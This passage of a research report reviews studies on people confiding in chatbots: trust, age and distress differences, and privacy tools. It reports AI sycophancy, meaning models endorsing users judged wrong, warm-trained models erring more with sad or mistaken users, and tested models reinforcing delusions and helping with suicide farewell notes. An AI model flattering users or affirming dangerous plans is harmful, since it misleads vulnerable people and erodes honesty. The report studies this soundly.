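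Participants tried to correct for this by asking for objections or both sides of an argument, and by comparing answers from different chatbots. One wished the chatbot would "fight with me a little bit more". Vecchione and colleagues argue that such efforts are hardest to keep up during distress, when people most need them. One participant said a chatbot's constant questions made her "spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist resolved the problem.

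The researchers also warn against treating continued use as evidence of trust. Some participants doubted the chatbot's advice but kept using it because they had no other support. A company therefore can't tell from the number of returning users how many of them believe what they read.

### Does agreement earn trust?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models sided with the user. They selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which the writer described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong, and forum users had decided they were. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behavior in 51 percent of these cases.

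The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. Of the replies that clearly approved or disapproved, 47 percent approved. A typical model gave such a reply to 1,432 statements, so it clearly endorsed only about a tenth of all the harmful acts. The models included GPT-4o and others that companies have since replaced.

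Cheng and colleagues then tested how agreement affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In a third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either agreed with them or disapproved. The table shows the effect of agreement, in points on seven-point scales.

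| What participants rated | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Seventy-five percent of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read agreeing ones.

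For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives a rough standard for which reply was right. Participants put more trust in the reply that most outsiders would have considered wrong, which is about the strongest evidence of over-trust that an experiment on personal advice can provide. Reddit users can be wrong, but the researchers also compared the models with other human judges and reached similar conclusions. The real disputes have no such standard, and some of those participants were probably in the right, in which case the agreeing chatbot gave them the better answer.

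Another weakness is that the study compared an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one. People may have trusted the agreeing chatbot more because they liked its support, or the other one less because they disliked its criticism. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with an agreeing chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, without telling them which was which. They made the neutral chatbot by running each of its replies through GPT-4o a second time to remove any approving language. When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent of participants chose the agreeing one, compared with the third expected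 if they had chosen at random.

People who chose the agreeing chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Its popularity therefore doesn't prove that people trust it too much.

Sometimes people mistake agreement for good judgment. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described a chatbot that agreed with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". When one group rated how objective the adviser was, agreement had a stronger effect on those who gave higher ratings.

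### Doubting the advice and following it anyway

People tend to trust a reply less if they think a machine wrote it. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from another person and the rest that it came from an AI, though an AI had written every reply. Participants told that a person had written it rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher and the adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher.

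Whether people were told the reply came from a person or a machine made no significant difference to how much it swayed them. Either way, agreement made them feel more justified and less willing to make amends. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, low stated trust evidently does little to protect people from being swayed. The 54 percent of Elon's respondents who did not report high trust in AI's advice may be influenced by it about as much as the others.

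People don't accept all the advice chatbots give them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Landes and colleagues, who varied the quality of the reasons an AI gave for its moral advice and found that few people adopted badly justified advice. That is encouraging, but a language model can usually produce a plausible reason for whatever the user already wants to do. The same paper cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships, but their well-being did not improve as a result.

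Many users nonetheless report benefits. In the Elon survey, 77 percent said they often or sometimes felt better after interacting with AI, while 16 percent said they often or sometimes felt worse. Fifty-nine percent found it very or moderately helpful for making personal decisions, and 51 percent for handling social situations. Jessica Dai, a Berkeley doctoral student who analyzed three years of Reddit conversations about AI, said in a story carried by Newsday that many people had used it in good ways, such as getting advice on connecting with a difficult parent.

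These reports matter because comfort is valuable in itself and users are the best judges of it, but they are weaker evidence that the advice was good. In the Elon survey, 73 percent often or sometimes felt confident after using AI, but in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery also made people surer of themselves. A survey about feelings can't show whether someone received sound advice or was only told they were right.

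### Less reliable when the user is sad

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found a real pattern like the one in the invented example, where the chatbot was less reliable in a crisis. They rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations to be warmer, intending to keep the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the warmer replies and compared each with its original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

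The original models got 4 to 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the subject. The warm versions made more mistakes on every subject, and their error rate on medical questions was 8.6 percentage points higher. The researchers also added sentences about the user's feelings or beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user asks for the capital of France and says they think it is London.

| What the message contained | Extra errors from the warm models (percentage points) |
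|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| The question and admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |

The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but most of the averages are smaller, so that range presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

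To check whether the training process itself had damaged the models, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on the knowledge test, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

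The study had no human users, and its questions had known answers, unlike most requests for personal advice. Commercial developers may also train for warmth more carefully than the researchers did. But the results matter for people who confide in chatbots, because these users are more likely than others to mention sadness and to hold a mistaken belief about themselves. A message such as "I'm so low, and I think it's because I stopped taking my vitamins" combines the two.

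Chatbots may persuade users more by agreeing with them than by sounding friendly. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement made a significant difference to how far participants thought they were in the right, but it made no significant difference whether the reply was warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. Training a model to be warm can therefore still affect users' judgment if it makes the model agree with them more.

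The most dangerous errors have become less common. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published tests of 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 percent of these conversations. The newest models did so in about 2 to 36 percent, and they almost never endorsed suicide.

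The newer models still often failed when the user presented a dangerous situation as a practical task. They helped with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested that the user was describing their own plans, and a few helped write farewell notes. A user in that state might take the chatbot's help as a sign that nothing was wrong.

These percentages don't show how often real users meet such replies, because Transluce deliberately included many difficult cases and used automated judges to score the conversations. The simulated conversations also averaged about 20 messages, while some of the users whose families have sued AI companies had been chatting for weeks. Transluce tested the older models through the developer API, and they may have behaved differently in the consumer apps. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about real mental health conversations, which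 made the simulations more realistic but meant that Transluce relied on companies whose products it was testing.

The results make it even harder to judge how much trust is appropriate. Someone who decided in 2024 that chatbots were dangerous for people with delusions may now be too wary of some models, though the worry is still justified for the worse ones. Few users know how their model compares with others, and a person in a delusional episode is especially badly placed to judge its replies.

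### After several weeks

Experiments that last a few minutes can't show whether trust grows or wears off, so Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks in early 2026. They randomly assigned them to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, all based on GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal matters, and were often considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

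Each week, the participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller for users of the agreeing chatbot than for users of the neutral one. By the end, users of the agreeing chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice.

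Users of the agreeing chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 points out of 7 compared with 5.70. Both effects are small, with Cohen's *d* of about 0.2, and the researchers had planned satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. Participants did not spend less time with other people. The study compared the agreeing chatbot with a neutral one, so it doesn't show that people would be happier with their friends if they used no chatbot.

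Flattery did not have all the effects that critics fear. Users of the agreeing chatbot were no less humble about their own opinions than users of the neutral one, and did not rate themselves significantly more favorably than the average person. An additional experiment with 1,099 people found no sign that flattery in one conversation turned participants against the people they discussed.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, some of them OpenAI staff, report a four-week trial of 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured emotional dependence, meaning how far people felt they needed the chatbot and how upset they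 would be without it.

People who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it compulsively. People who used it for longer each day were also more dependent and lonelier. But the researchers did not assign anyone to trust the chatbot or to use it heavily. They measured trust only at the end, so dependence could have led to trust. Lonely people may also have chosen to talk longer.

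The random assignment gives firmer evidence about confiding. People assigned to discuss personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly less dependent but slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics. These differences faded among people who used the chatbot for longer. Talking about oneself therefore doesn't seem to create dependence automatically, at least when a researcher sets the topic.

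The trial can't show whether chatbot use increases or reduces loneliness overall, because every participant used a chatbot. It also provides little evidence about the heaviest users, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, while some diary entries in the study by Vecchione and colleagues described sessions of up to four hours. Dependence is also different from over-trust, because a person can need a chatbot's company at night and still doubt its advice.

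### From confidant to adviser

Someone who trusts a chatbot with a secret may also come to trust its advice about it. No experiment described here tests this directly, but the work by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest. The 228 people in a first survey considered emotional support much more important from someone close to them than from AI, but information equally important from both. When another 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot, those with the agreeing version rated its emotional support higher than those with the neutral one did (*d* = 0.54), but both groups rated its information about the same (*d* = 0.07).

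In the three-week study, people who used the agreeing chatbot became more inclined to ask it for advice, mainly because they felt it understood them. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59 percent of the effect, while feeling more certain did not explain it. This share is imprecise because it overlaps with other explanations, such as finding the conversations helpful. The researchers randomly assigned how agreeable the chatbot was but not how understood people felt, so something else about the agreeing chatbot could be responsible.

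The experiments by Cheng and colleagues fit this account, since people trusted both the chatbot's integrity and its ability more when it agreed with them. But people can feel understood by a chatbot, or think it honest, without believing that it will keep a secret. Among Elon's respondents, 46 percent highly trusted AI's advice but only 31 percent its confidentiality, so at least 15 percent highly trusted the first but not the second. To test whether one kind of trust leads to the other, researchers could promise some participants that nobody would see their conversations, then compare how closely the two groups followed the same advice.

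Confiding can also make bad advice harder to catch, even if it doesn't make people trust the advice more. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to name someone they would normally consult about a problem, and then to discuss the problem with a chatbot. Those who talked to the version that agreed with them felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (*d* = 0.26), and expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand (*d* = 0.18). These effects are small, but a friend or relative is often the person who would notice that the advice was wrong. Among Elon's respondents, 39 percent had told AI things they would not tell other people, and on those subjects they may have nobody else to check its advice.

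## How do the concerns differ by age, distress and country?

Younger adults in Elon's survey told AI more secrets than older ones did and were more confident that those secrets would stay private. Pew found in 2026 that about one in five Americans under 30 used chatbots for emotional support, roughly twice the share of all adults. About half of under-30s said that chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness. These may be entirely different people from those who used chatbots for support, since four in five under-30s didn't, and those who think it harmful have a good reason to avoid it.

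### Teenagers and young adults

The most detailed figures on younger people come from Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026), a survey for France's privacy regulator, CNIL, and the insurer Groupe VYV. In January 2026, Ipsos BVA questioned 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, drawn from its online panel with quotas for age, gender and region.

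The table shows how easy the 1,000 French respondents found it to talk about their problems with various people and with AI tools such as ChatGPT. "Anxious" means a score of at least 10 on a seven-question screening test, which suggests an anxiety disorder but doesn't diagnose one. Twenty-eight percent scored that high.

| Easy to talk to about problems (France) | All | Not anxious | Anxious | Now seeing a psychologist or psychiatrist |
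|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 68% | 74% | 55% | 74% |
| Parents | 61% | 71% | 36% | 53% |
| AI tools | 51% | 49% | 58% | 62% |
| A health professional, such as a family doctor | 49% | 54% | 38% | 68% |
| A psychologist | 37% | 35% | 42% | 74% |

Barbier and Marchandon, who covered the survey for Reuters, wrote that 51 percent of all 3,800 people found it easy to talk to AI and 37 percent to a psychologist, but those figures are for France alone. In the other three countries, 56 or 57 percent found it easy to talk to AI and 32 to 38 percent to a psychologist.

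Much of the gap between chatbots and psychologists probably comes from familiarity. Eighty-six percent of the French respondents used AI tools, while many had presumably never met a psychologist. Respondents in treatment found a psychologist easier to talk to than AI, though this comparison slightly favors psychologists because people who find therapy difficult are more likely to have stopped going.

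Between 49 and 53 percent of each age group found AI easy to talk to. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 85 percent found parents easy to talk to and 81 percent said the same of friends, compared with 42 and 57 percent of people aged 23 to 25. So chatbots rank higher among young adults because young adults find parents and friends harder to talk to than children do.

Forty-eight percent of the French respondents used AI for intimate or personal matters, compared with 54 percent in Sweden, 62 percent in Ireland and 63 percent in Germany. This includes asking for advice about stress, sadness or anger, problems with people close to them, or conflicts, so even asking how to answer an insult would count. Thirty-five percent of these French users, or about one in six of all the young people surveyed in France, said one reason was to talk about things they tell nobody.

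*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7 percent of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England had used chatbots for that purpose. By contrast, even among French 11- and 12-year-olds, 35 percent used AI for personal matters. The wording of the questions must explain much of the difference, because a student who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam is unlikely to call that mental health support. Nearly all the English students who had used chatbots for such support were also getting help from friends, family or professionals, and about two-thirds still wanted more.

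Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) surveyed American 13- to 17-year-olds. Seventy-two percent had used a companion at least once, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. About a third of the users, or about a quarter of all American teenagers, had chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person. This is consistent with the English result, because a student can talk to friends about most things and still take one subject only to a chatbot.

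Half of the American teenagers surveyed distrusted the advice AI companions gave, and eighty percent put real friendships first. Younger teenagers trusted companions significantly more than older ones, the pattern that worries people most. Common Sense Media, which campaigns to ban companions for minors, emphasized the risks more than the teenagers' skepticism in its announcement.

### What young people believe about secrecy

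Ipsos BVA asked its French respondents whether people who talk to AI about their private lives can trust it to keep what they say secret. Twenty-two percent answered "yes, completely", 34 percent "yes, partly" and 44 percent "no". It also asked whether people can trust AI to make sure that nobody uses what they say, and 17 percent answered "yes, completely", 34 percent "yes, partly" and 49 percent "no".

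The first question is close to horizontal privacy and the second to vertical privacy, although a staff member who reads a chat would violate both. Few surveys ask about the two separately. The answers differ by only five points, so young people in France seem nearly as doubtful that a chatbot keeps secrets as they are about what companies do with those secrets. *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (CNIL, 2026) reports in its summary that 80 percent don't fully trust AI, but that figure includes everyone who trusts it partly.

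Only 32 percent of the French respondents said they knew what happens to the information people give AI. The share was 20 percent at ages 11 and 12 and 41 percent at ages 23 to 25. It was 44 percent among those who used AI for personal matters, which implies about 21 percent among everyone else. Ipsos BVA didn't test whether the people who said they knew were right.

Thirty percent of the young people who used AI for personal matters agreed that AI is never wrong, compared with 13 percent of those who didn't, and 51 percent thought it gave better advice than humans, compared with 18 percent. People who hold these beliefs may also be too quick to assume that they understand what the company does. The survey can't show whether trusting AI led them to confide in it or confiding in it increased their trust.

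Muldoon and Mullally (2025) surveyed 1,160 people aged 18 to 24 in the UK through Prolific for *Me, myself and AI*, a report from the Autonomy Institute, a British research organization. Forty-eight percent said they would be comfortable discussing their mental health with a "confidential" AI companion, and 37 percent said they would be uncomfortable. In practice, users can't be sure that a companion is confidential. In an earlier YouGov poll, 31 percent of young people were comfortable discussing their mental health with an AI chatbot. The word "confidential" may explain some of the difference. The sample may too, because people who take paid surveys online are probably more at ease with technology than most.

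Only 24 percent of the British sample trusted a companion's advice completely or quite a lot, about half the share in Elon's survey. But Elon's respondents all used AI for social or emotional purposes, while a fifth of the British sample had never used a companion.

Thirty-one percent of the British respondents had shared personal details with a companion, while 40 percent had asked one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. At least 9 percent had therefore sought emotional help without thinking they had shared personal details. Muldoon and Mullally take the 31 percent as a sign of caution, but some respondents may have understood "personal details" to mean a name or an address and not counted what they had written about their feelings. That would fit Kwesi and colleagues' idea of intangible vulnerability, and the survey would then understate how much young people disclose.

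### People in distress

Dorit Hadar Shoval and other psychologists at Tel-Hai, a university in northern Israel, surveyed 584 adults who had used generative AI in the past year. Of these, 29.3 percent had asked it for emotional support, advice on coping or help with their mental health, as had 47 percent of those in severe distress. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, the researchers recruited people aged 18 to 70 through an online panel in November 2025 and counted anyone who had made even one such request. They didn't measure whether the conversations helped. The survey included only people who already used generative AI, so the 47 percent doesn't apply to all severely distressed people.

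Other surveys also found that people in more distress were more likely to use AI for personal or emotional reasons. CRÉDOC, a French institute that studies living conditions, asked people which of five complaints they had suffered in the past four weeks: insomnia, back pain, headaches, nervousness and depression. Those with four or five were nearly three times as likely as those with none to use AI for emotional or relational purposes. Fordham University describes a study of 675 students at an art and design school and a large public university in the United States. Students with moderate or severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidal thoughts were about twice as likely as other students to have used AI for their mental health.

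| People surveyed | Comparison group | People in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli adults who use generative AI | 29% (all users) | 47% (severe distress) |
| French people aged 11 to 25 | 48% (all) | 68% (anxious) |
| French public | 6% (no complaints) | 17% (four or five complaints) |
| American students | 18% (all) | Roughly double |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because each survey defined distress and use in its own way. But the link between distress and use appears in all four, so it is one of the better-established differences between groups of users. Its cause is less clear. Distress may lead people to use chatbots, heavy use may make people feel worse, and loneliness could contribute to both. In CRÉDOC's survey, 40 percent of people who used AI this way always or often felt alone, compared with 18 percent of everyone else. Familiarity with AI matters too.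 In the American student study, using AI for things like schoolwork or planning a trip was one of the strongest predictors of asking it about mental health.

*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a preprint on the 584 Israeli users, reports that people who avoid emotional closeness were less likely to seek support from AI than others in similar distress. This suggests that people who are guarded with others are also guarded with chatbots.

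*The Relational Amplifier*, another preprint on 584 adults, probably the same ones, examined how insecure people felt about the AI itself, using a questionnaire about close relationships adapted to ask about AI. People who saw the AI as more humanlike felt less insecure about it if they were in little distress, but more insecure if they were highly distressed. The preprint warns that humanlike design may worsen anxiety in vulnerable users, but the study measured how humanlike people thought the AI was and didn't vary its design. People who are already anxious about a chatbot may also come to see it as more humanlike.

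These surveys show that distressed people confide more, but not that they worry less about who sees what they write. The evidence that they worry less comes mainly from Kwesi and colleagues' interviews, in which seven people put immediate relief ahead of possible harm. The French survey suggests that distressed users have more to lose if others see their chats. Among young people who used AI for personal matters, 43 percent of those with anxiety did so partly to talk about things they tell nobody else, compared with 31 percent of the others.

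### Countries and stigma

Most comparisons between countries are guesses, because researchers in each place asked different people different questions. But in the Ipsos BVA survey, young people in four countries answered the same questionnaire in the same weeks. Forty-six percent in Germany and Ireland said they knew what happens to information given to AI, compared with 37 percent in Sweden and 32 percent in France. Confiding was also more common in the countries where more young people said they knew this, and within France, those who confided felt better informed. European Union data protection law applies in all four countries, so legal protection is unlikely to explain the differences between them. Four countries are too few to support a firmer explanation.

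People often suggest stigma as a reason for differences between groups. In the American student study, for example, Asian students were more likely to seek support from AI, possibly because some of them found it hard to discuss mental illness at home, though this is a guess. Interviews with people who face stigma directly provide better evidence.

*A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot* (Humphries, Msimango and colleagues, 2026) involved 44 people aged 18 to 29 at a clinic in Pietermaritzburg, South Africa, between August and October 2024. Twenty-one were men who have sex with men and 23 were transgender women. All had mild or moderate symptoms of depression, and about half had HIV. Twenty-one of the 44 never had someone to share their most private worries with, or had someone only a little of the time.

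The participants tried a Telegram counseling chatbot that the researchers had built on an OpenAI model. Ten then gave interviews. The other 34 also had a session with a human counselor and took part in focus groups.

Privacy and anonymity were among the chatbot's main attractions. One participant said, "I don't have to worry about people judging me for seeking help." Another found it easier to confide in something they couldn't see. Some trusted the chatbot because of the organizations behind it, or because they could lock the phone it was on. Many still preferred a human counselor, whose face they could see.

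The same people could be suspicious of whoever ran the chatbot. One man was comfortable partly because it didn't ask for his details. When the interviewer asked whether he would provide them, he refused and asked, "Who will be controlling it?" Another participant feared that a hacker could pose as the chatbot. Someone in a focus group asked where the server was and wanted an option to erase all their data.

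Privacy from companies still mattered to these participants despite the stigma. Anonymity protected the man with the question from both the people around him and whoever controlled the chatbot. If the service had required a name or a phone number, as many commercial chatbots do, he might have had to choose between these two kinds of privacy.

A German study found less concern about data. In *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth* (Kuhlmeier, Bauch and colleagues, 2025), 14 people aged 14 to 17 who had or had recovered from depression tried a scripted prototype called Cady. The researchers recruited them in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Only two doubted their data would be secure. Six had experienced stigma, and one worried that others would think a person who sees a therapist is "sick in the head". Twelve said they would be less anxious about using a chatbot than seeing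 a human therapist, mostly because they wouldn't fear the chatbot's reaction.

Kuhlmeier and colleagues concluded that the teenagers saw chatbots as more private than therapists. The researchers couldn't tell whether the teenagers were unconcerned about their data or assumed that a chatbot for depression would protect it. The second explanation is plausible because a university team was showing the teenagers the prototype.

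The South African participants may have been warier because exposure could harm them more. But the two groups also differed in age, in the chatbot they used and in what they had heard about AI by then, so the studies can't establish this. The South African interviewer also brought up personal details, which may have prompted participants to mention a worry that the German teenagers had no occasion to raise. Both studies recruited people through clinics or other professional contacts, so they probably missed people whom stigma keeps from seeking any help. Those people are the most likely to worry above all about family and neighbors finding out.

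The balance may also depend on the law. South Africa's constitution forbids discrimination based on sexual orientation, so the participants had more to fear from relatives and neighbors than from the state. In countries that prosecute people for gay sex, a company's record of a conversation could be as dangerous as gossip from a relative.

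## What protections do users ask for, and do they work?

Most of the protections users ask for would spare them the work of protecting themselves. In Kwesi and colleagues' study, nine of the 21 participants wanted the chatbot to recognize when a conversation turned to mental health and offer a privacy prompt or a disappearing chat. One suggested a pop-up such as "This is private. Do you want to proceed?", and another suggested a "support mode" that would let her delete the conversation afterward. Thirteen thought chatbot companies were not open enough about how they handled data, and one wanted the maker of Grok to explain in "plain English" where his information went.

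Five of the 21 participants wanted legal limits on the use of mental health data. One complained that a billion-dollar company could disregard "a relatively small million dollar fine". But more participants held companies chiefly responsible for protecting data than held the government responsible.

Users of companion apps also want control over what they have already said. In the Reddit posts that Azam and colleagues collected, one user wanted old chats to "go away forever". Others wanted to stop their chats being used for training, or asked for a safe platform that ran on their own device. One wanted to know which developers and support staff could read conversations, and how the company would protect a user's chats if that user later worked there. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, one woman found the button for turning off training "hidden away in a corner" and felt the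 company had deceived her all along.

These requests show where people feel exposed, but not which protections they would use. Some participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study had not changed existing privacy settings, including ones they said would make them more comfortable. The researchers therefore propose that companies store chats only briefly by default and let users opt in to longer storage.

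### Warnings at the moment of disclosure

A warning can prevent a disclosure only if it appears before the message leaves the user's device. The panel that Nezhad and colleagues showed their ten students used a browser program that scanned each message when the student pressed "send". If the program found a name, an email or street address, a phone number, a Social Security number or a date of birth, it held the message and opened the panel beside the chat. The student could still send the message unchanged.

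Without the panel, eight of the ten students gave no sign of thinking about privacy. Of the nine who tried to send sensitive details with the panel, three disguised everything the program flagged, five disguised some of it, and one sent it all undisguised. Four students also began cutting out details by hand before sending their messages.

The panel included shortcuts to two ChatGPT settings, one for opting out of training and one for turning off memory. Nobody looked for either setting in the first session, although both were in the menu. In the second session, eight students noticed the shortcuts and five used at least one.

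However, the researchers deliberately designed the program to ignore health and financial details, to see whether students would look for those themselves. Only one did. Four others noticed or suspected such details but did nothing. People may take the absence of a warning to mean that the rest is safe to send. A similar tool on a real chatbot would catch a therapist's phone number but let through an account of a suicide attempt.

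Using one protection can also lead people to drop another. One student stopped disguising details after he opted out of training because he trusted the company's promise. But opting out only stops the company from training on his chats.

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) hoped that the panel would teach people something lasting. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, they explain that people busy with a chatbot often fail to apply what they have learned about privacy elsewhere. They put short answers to common questions in the panel, and surveyed the same ten students at least a week before the sessions and at least a week after. Neither the sessions nor the surveys had a comparison group that never saw the panel.

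The privacy prompt that Kwesi and colleagues' participants asked for would have to detect what a user is talking about, which is harder than spotting a phone number. It is probably feasible, since companies already scan chats for signs of suicidal thoughts. Kwesi and colleagues recommend such a warning, but their sample text only tells users that the chatbot is not a licensed therapist and points them to confidential crisis support. It doesn't mention who can read the chat, which is what the participants wanted to know. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a privacy prompt on people confiding real troubles.

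### Removing identifying details

Software can also hide personal details in a message for the user. Rescriber, a research tool that works in the browser, finds personal information in a draft and replaces it with a placeholder, such as "[NAME]", or a more general term. In the *Beyond PII* experiment, 240 Americans rewrote comments to hide a fact about the writer, and Wang and colleagues ran the same comments through Rescriber.

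| Who rewrote the comment | Share of rewrites that hid the fact |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, using general terms | 12% |

Rescriber's percentages cover only the 78 percent of comments in which it found any personal information. The pool held 32 comments, so it succeeded with about six when it used placeholders and about three when it used general terms. Its developers designed it to remove explicit identifiers, not clues, which explains much of the poor result. One writer mentioned travel photos taken by "my wife". Replacing that phrase with a placeholder hid the marriage, but replacing it with "a family member" did not, because the model inferred that people with families are often married.

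People are also poor at judging when they need such a tool. Before rewriting each comment, participants guessed which of eight facts a model could infer from it. They recognized the right one 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random guessing. They did best on location, at 67 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent.

ChatGPT's better score is of limited use to someone who wants to hide things from OpenAI, because they would have to send ChatGPT the original message first. A model running on the user's own device could do the rewriting and avoid this problem. But no tool can disguise the subject of the conversation, because a user who hides their town still has to mention their depression to get advice about it. In the simulated mental health chats that Wang and colleagues studied, a model could work out sensitive facts even though the simulated users kept their personal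 details vague.

### Chats that disappear

Temporary chats already exist, though the company may keep a copy for a while. The closest experiment to a test of such chats is *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), in which 127 Americans chatted with a bot twice, about a day apart. For some, the bot introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember them. For the others, it was a "friendly companion" that would remember them, and it displayed the first conversation above the second. One session was about loneliness and lost relationships, and the other was about hobbies.

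On the emotional questions, people were more comfortable opening up to the "stranger" than to the chatbot that remembered them (5.98 versus 5.54 out of 7). Nearly all of the difference came from people who discussed loneliness in their first session. Those who had already chatted about music and cooking were about equally comfortable with both chatbots, and enjoyed the emotional conversation more with the one that remembered them. A promise to forget may therefore help most when a chatbot asks something personal before the user has got to know it.

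The promise had less effect on what people disclosed. They rated themselves equally honest with both bots. They wrote more to the "stranger" about emotional subjects (86 words compared with 73), but the difference could have been due to chance. Besides differing in memory, the bots described themselves differently, one as a stranger and the other as a companion. The conversations followed a script and typically lasted about three minutes.

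The researchers logged every message in both groups, mainly to fix technical problems and count words, but did not read them. Participants who talked to the "stranger" felt more comfortable even though the server stored their messages too. Temporary chats could also make people feel more comfortable if they take "temporary" to mean that no copy exists.

They also do little for someone who has had a companion for a year and wants it to forget one painful story without losing the rest. That person needs an editable list of memories, which some chatbots offer. But no experiment seems to have tested whether such a list changes what people disclose, or whether they understand that deleting a memory may leave the original chat in place. Azam and colleagues also point to a technical obstacle to full deletion. The surest way to remove a chat's influence from a trained model is to retrain the model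 without that chat, which is expensive, and researchers are still working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning.

### Running the model at home

Running a model on one's own computer keeps the conversation away from chatbot companies, but models that fit on an ordinary laptop are less capable than those companies run on their servers, and setting one up takes some skill.

The evidence on how running a model locally changes people's behavior is correlational. *PrivacySIM* (2026) reanalyzes a survey in which Zufferey and colleagues asked 422 people, mostly in Europe, how often they shared ten kinds of personal data with chatbots. Among the 277 chatbot users in the reanalysis, those who ran a model themselves reported sharing most kinds of data more often. *PrivacySIM* suggests that they felt more in control, but people may also install a local model because they already have sensitive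 material to work on. No experiment seems to have assigned people to use either a local model or a hosted one.

If the model really does run locally, the protection is real, and it is reasonable for users to share more with it. But they give up the company's safeguards. Nobody will review a conversation about suicide or alert a trusted contact, and users have to judge the model's advice on their own.

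### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Several laws require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine. The reminder is easy to provide and enforce, but many people who confide in a chatbot already know this. A man in Vecchione and colleagues' study who had built a romantic companion chatbot told it, "I know you're not real", and said that his heart rate still went up when they talked.

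People come to see chatbots as more human over time. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that participants whose chatbot came to seem more humanlike also tended to grow more attached to it (a correlation of 0.43). The study didn't test whether reminding people that a chatbot isn't human would reverse either change. No experiments have measured how such reminders affect what people disclose in long relationships with a chatbot.

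Reminding users that a chatbot is an AI could make them less careful, since participants in the SimSensei experiment feared judgment less when they believed they were talking to a computer. Users may take the reminder to mean that nobody is listening. Reminding them that a company keeps the conversation would be more useful for privacy.

### The dispute over notices

Lawmakers often respond to these worries by requiring companies to tell users more. Vecchione and colleagues expect such rules to change little, because their participants recognized the risks but kept confiding in chatbots for lack of other help. The researchers call this a "deficit of options".

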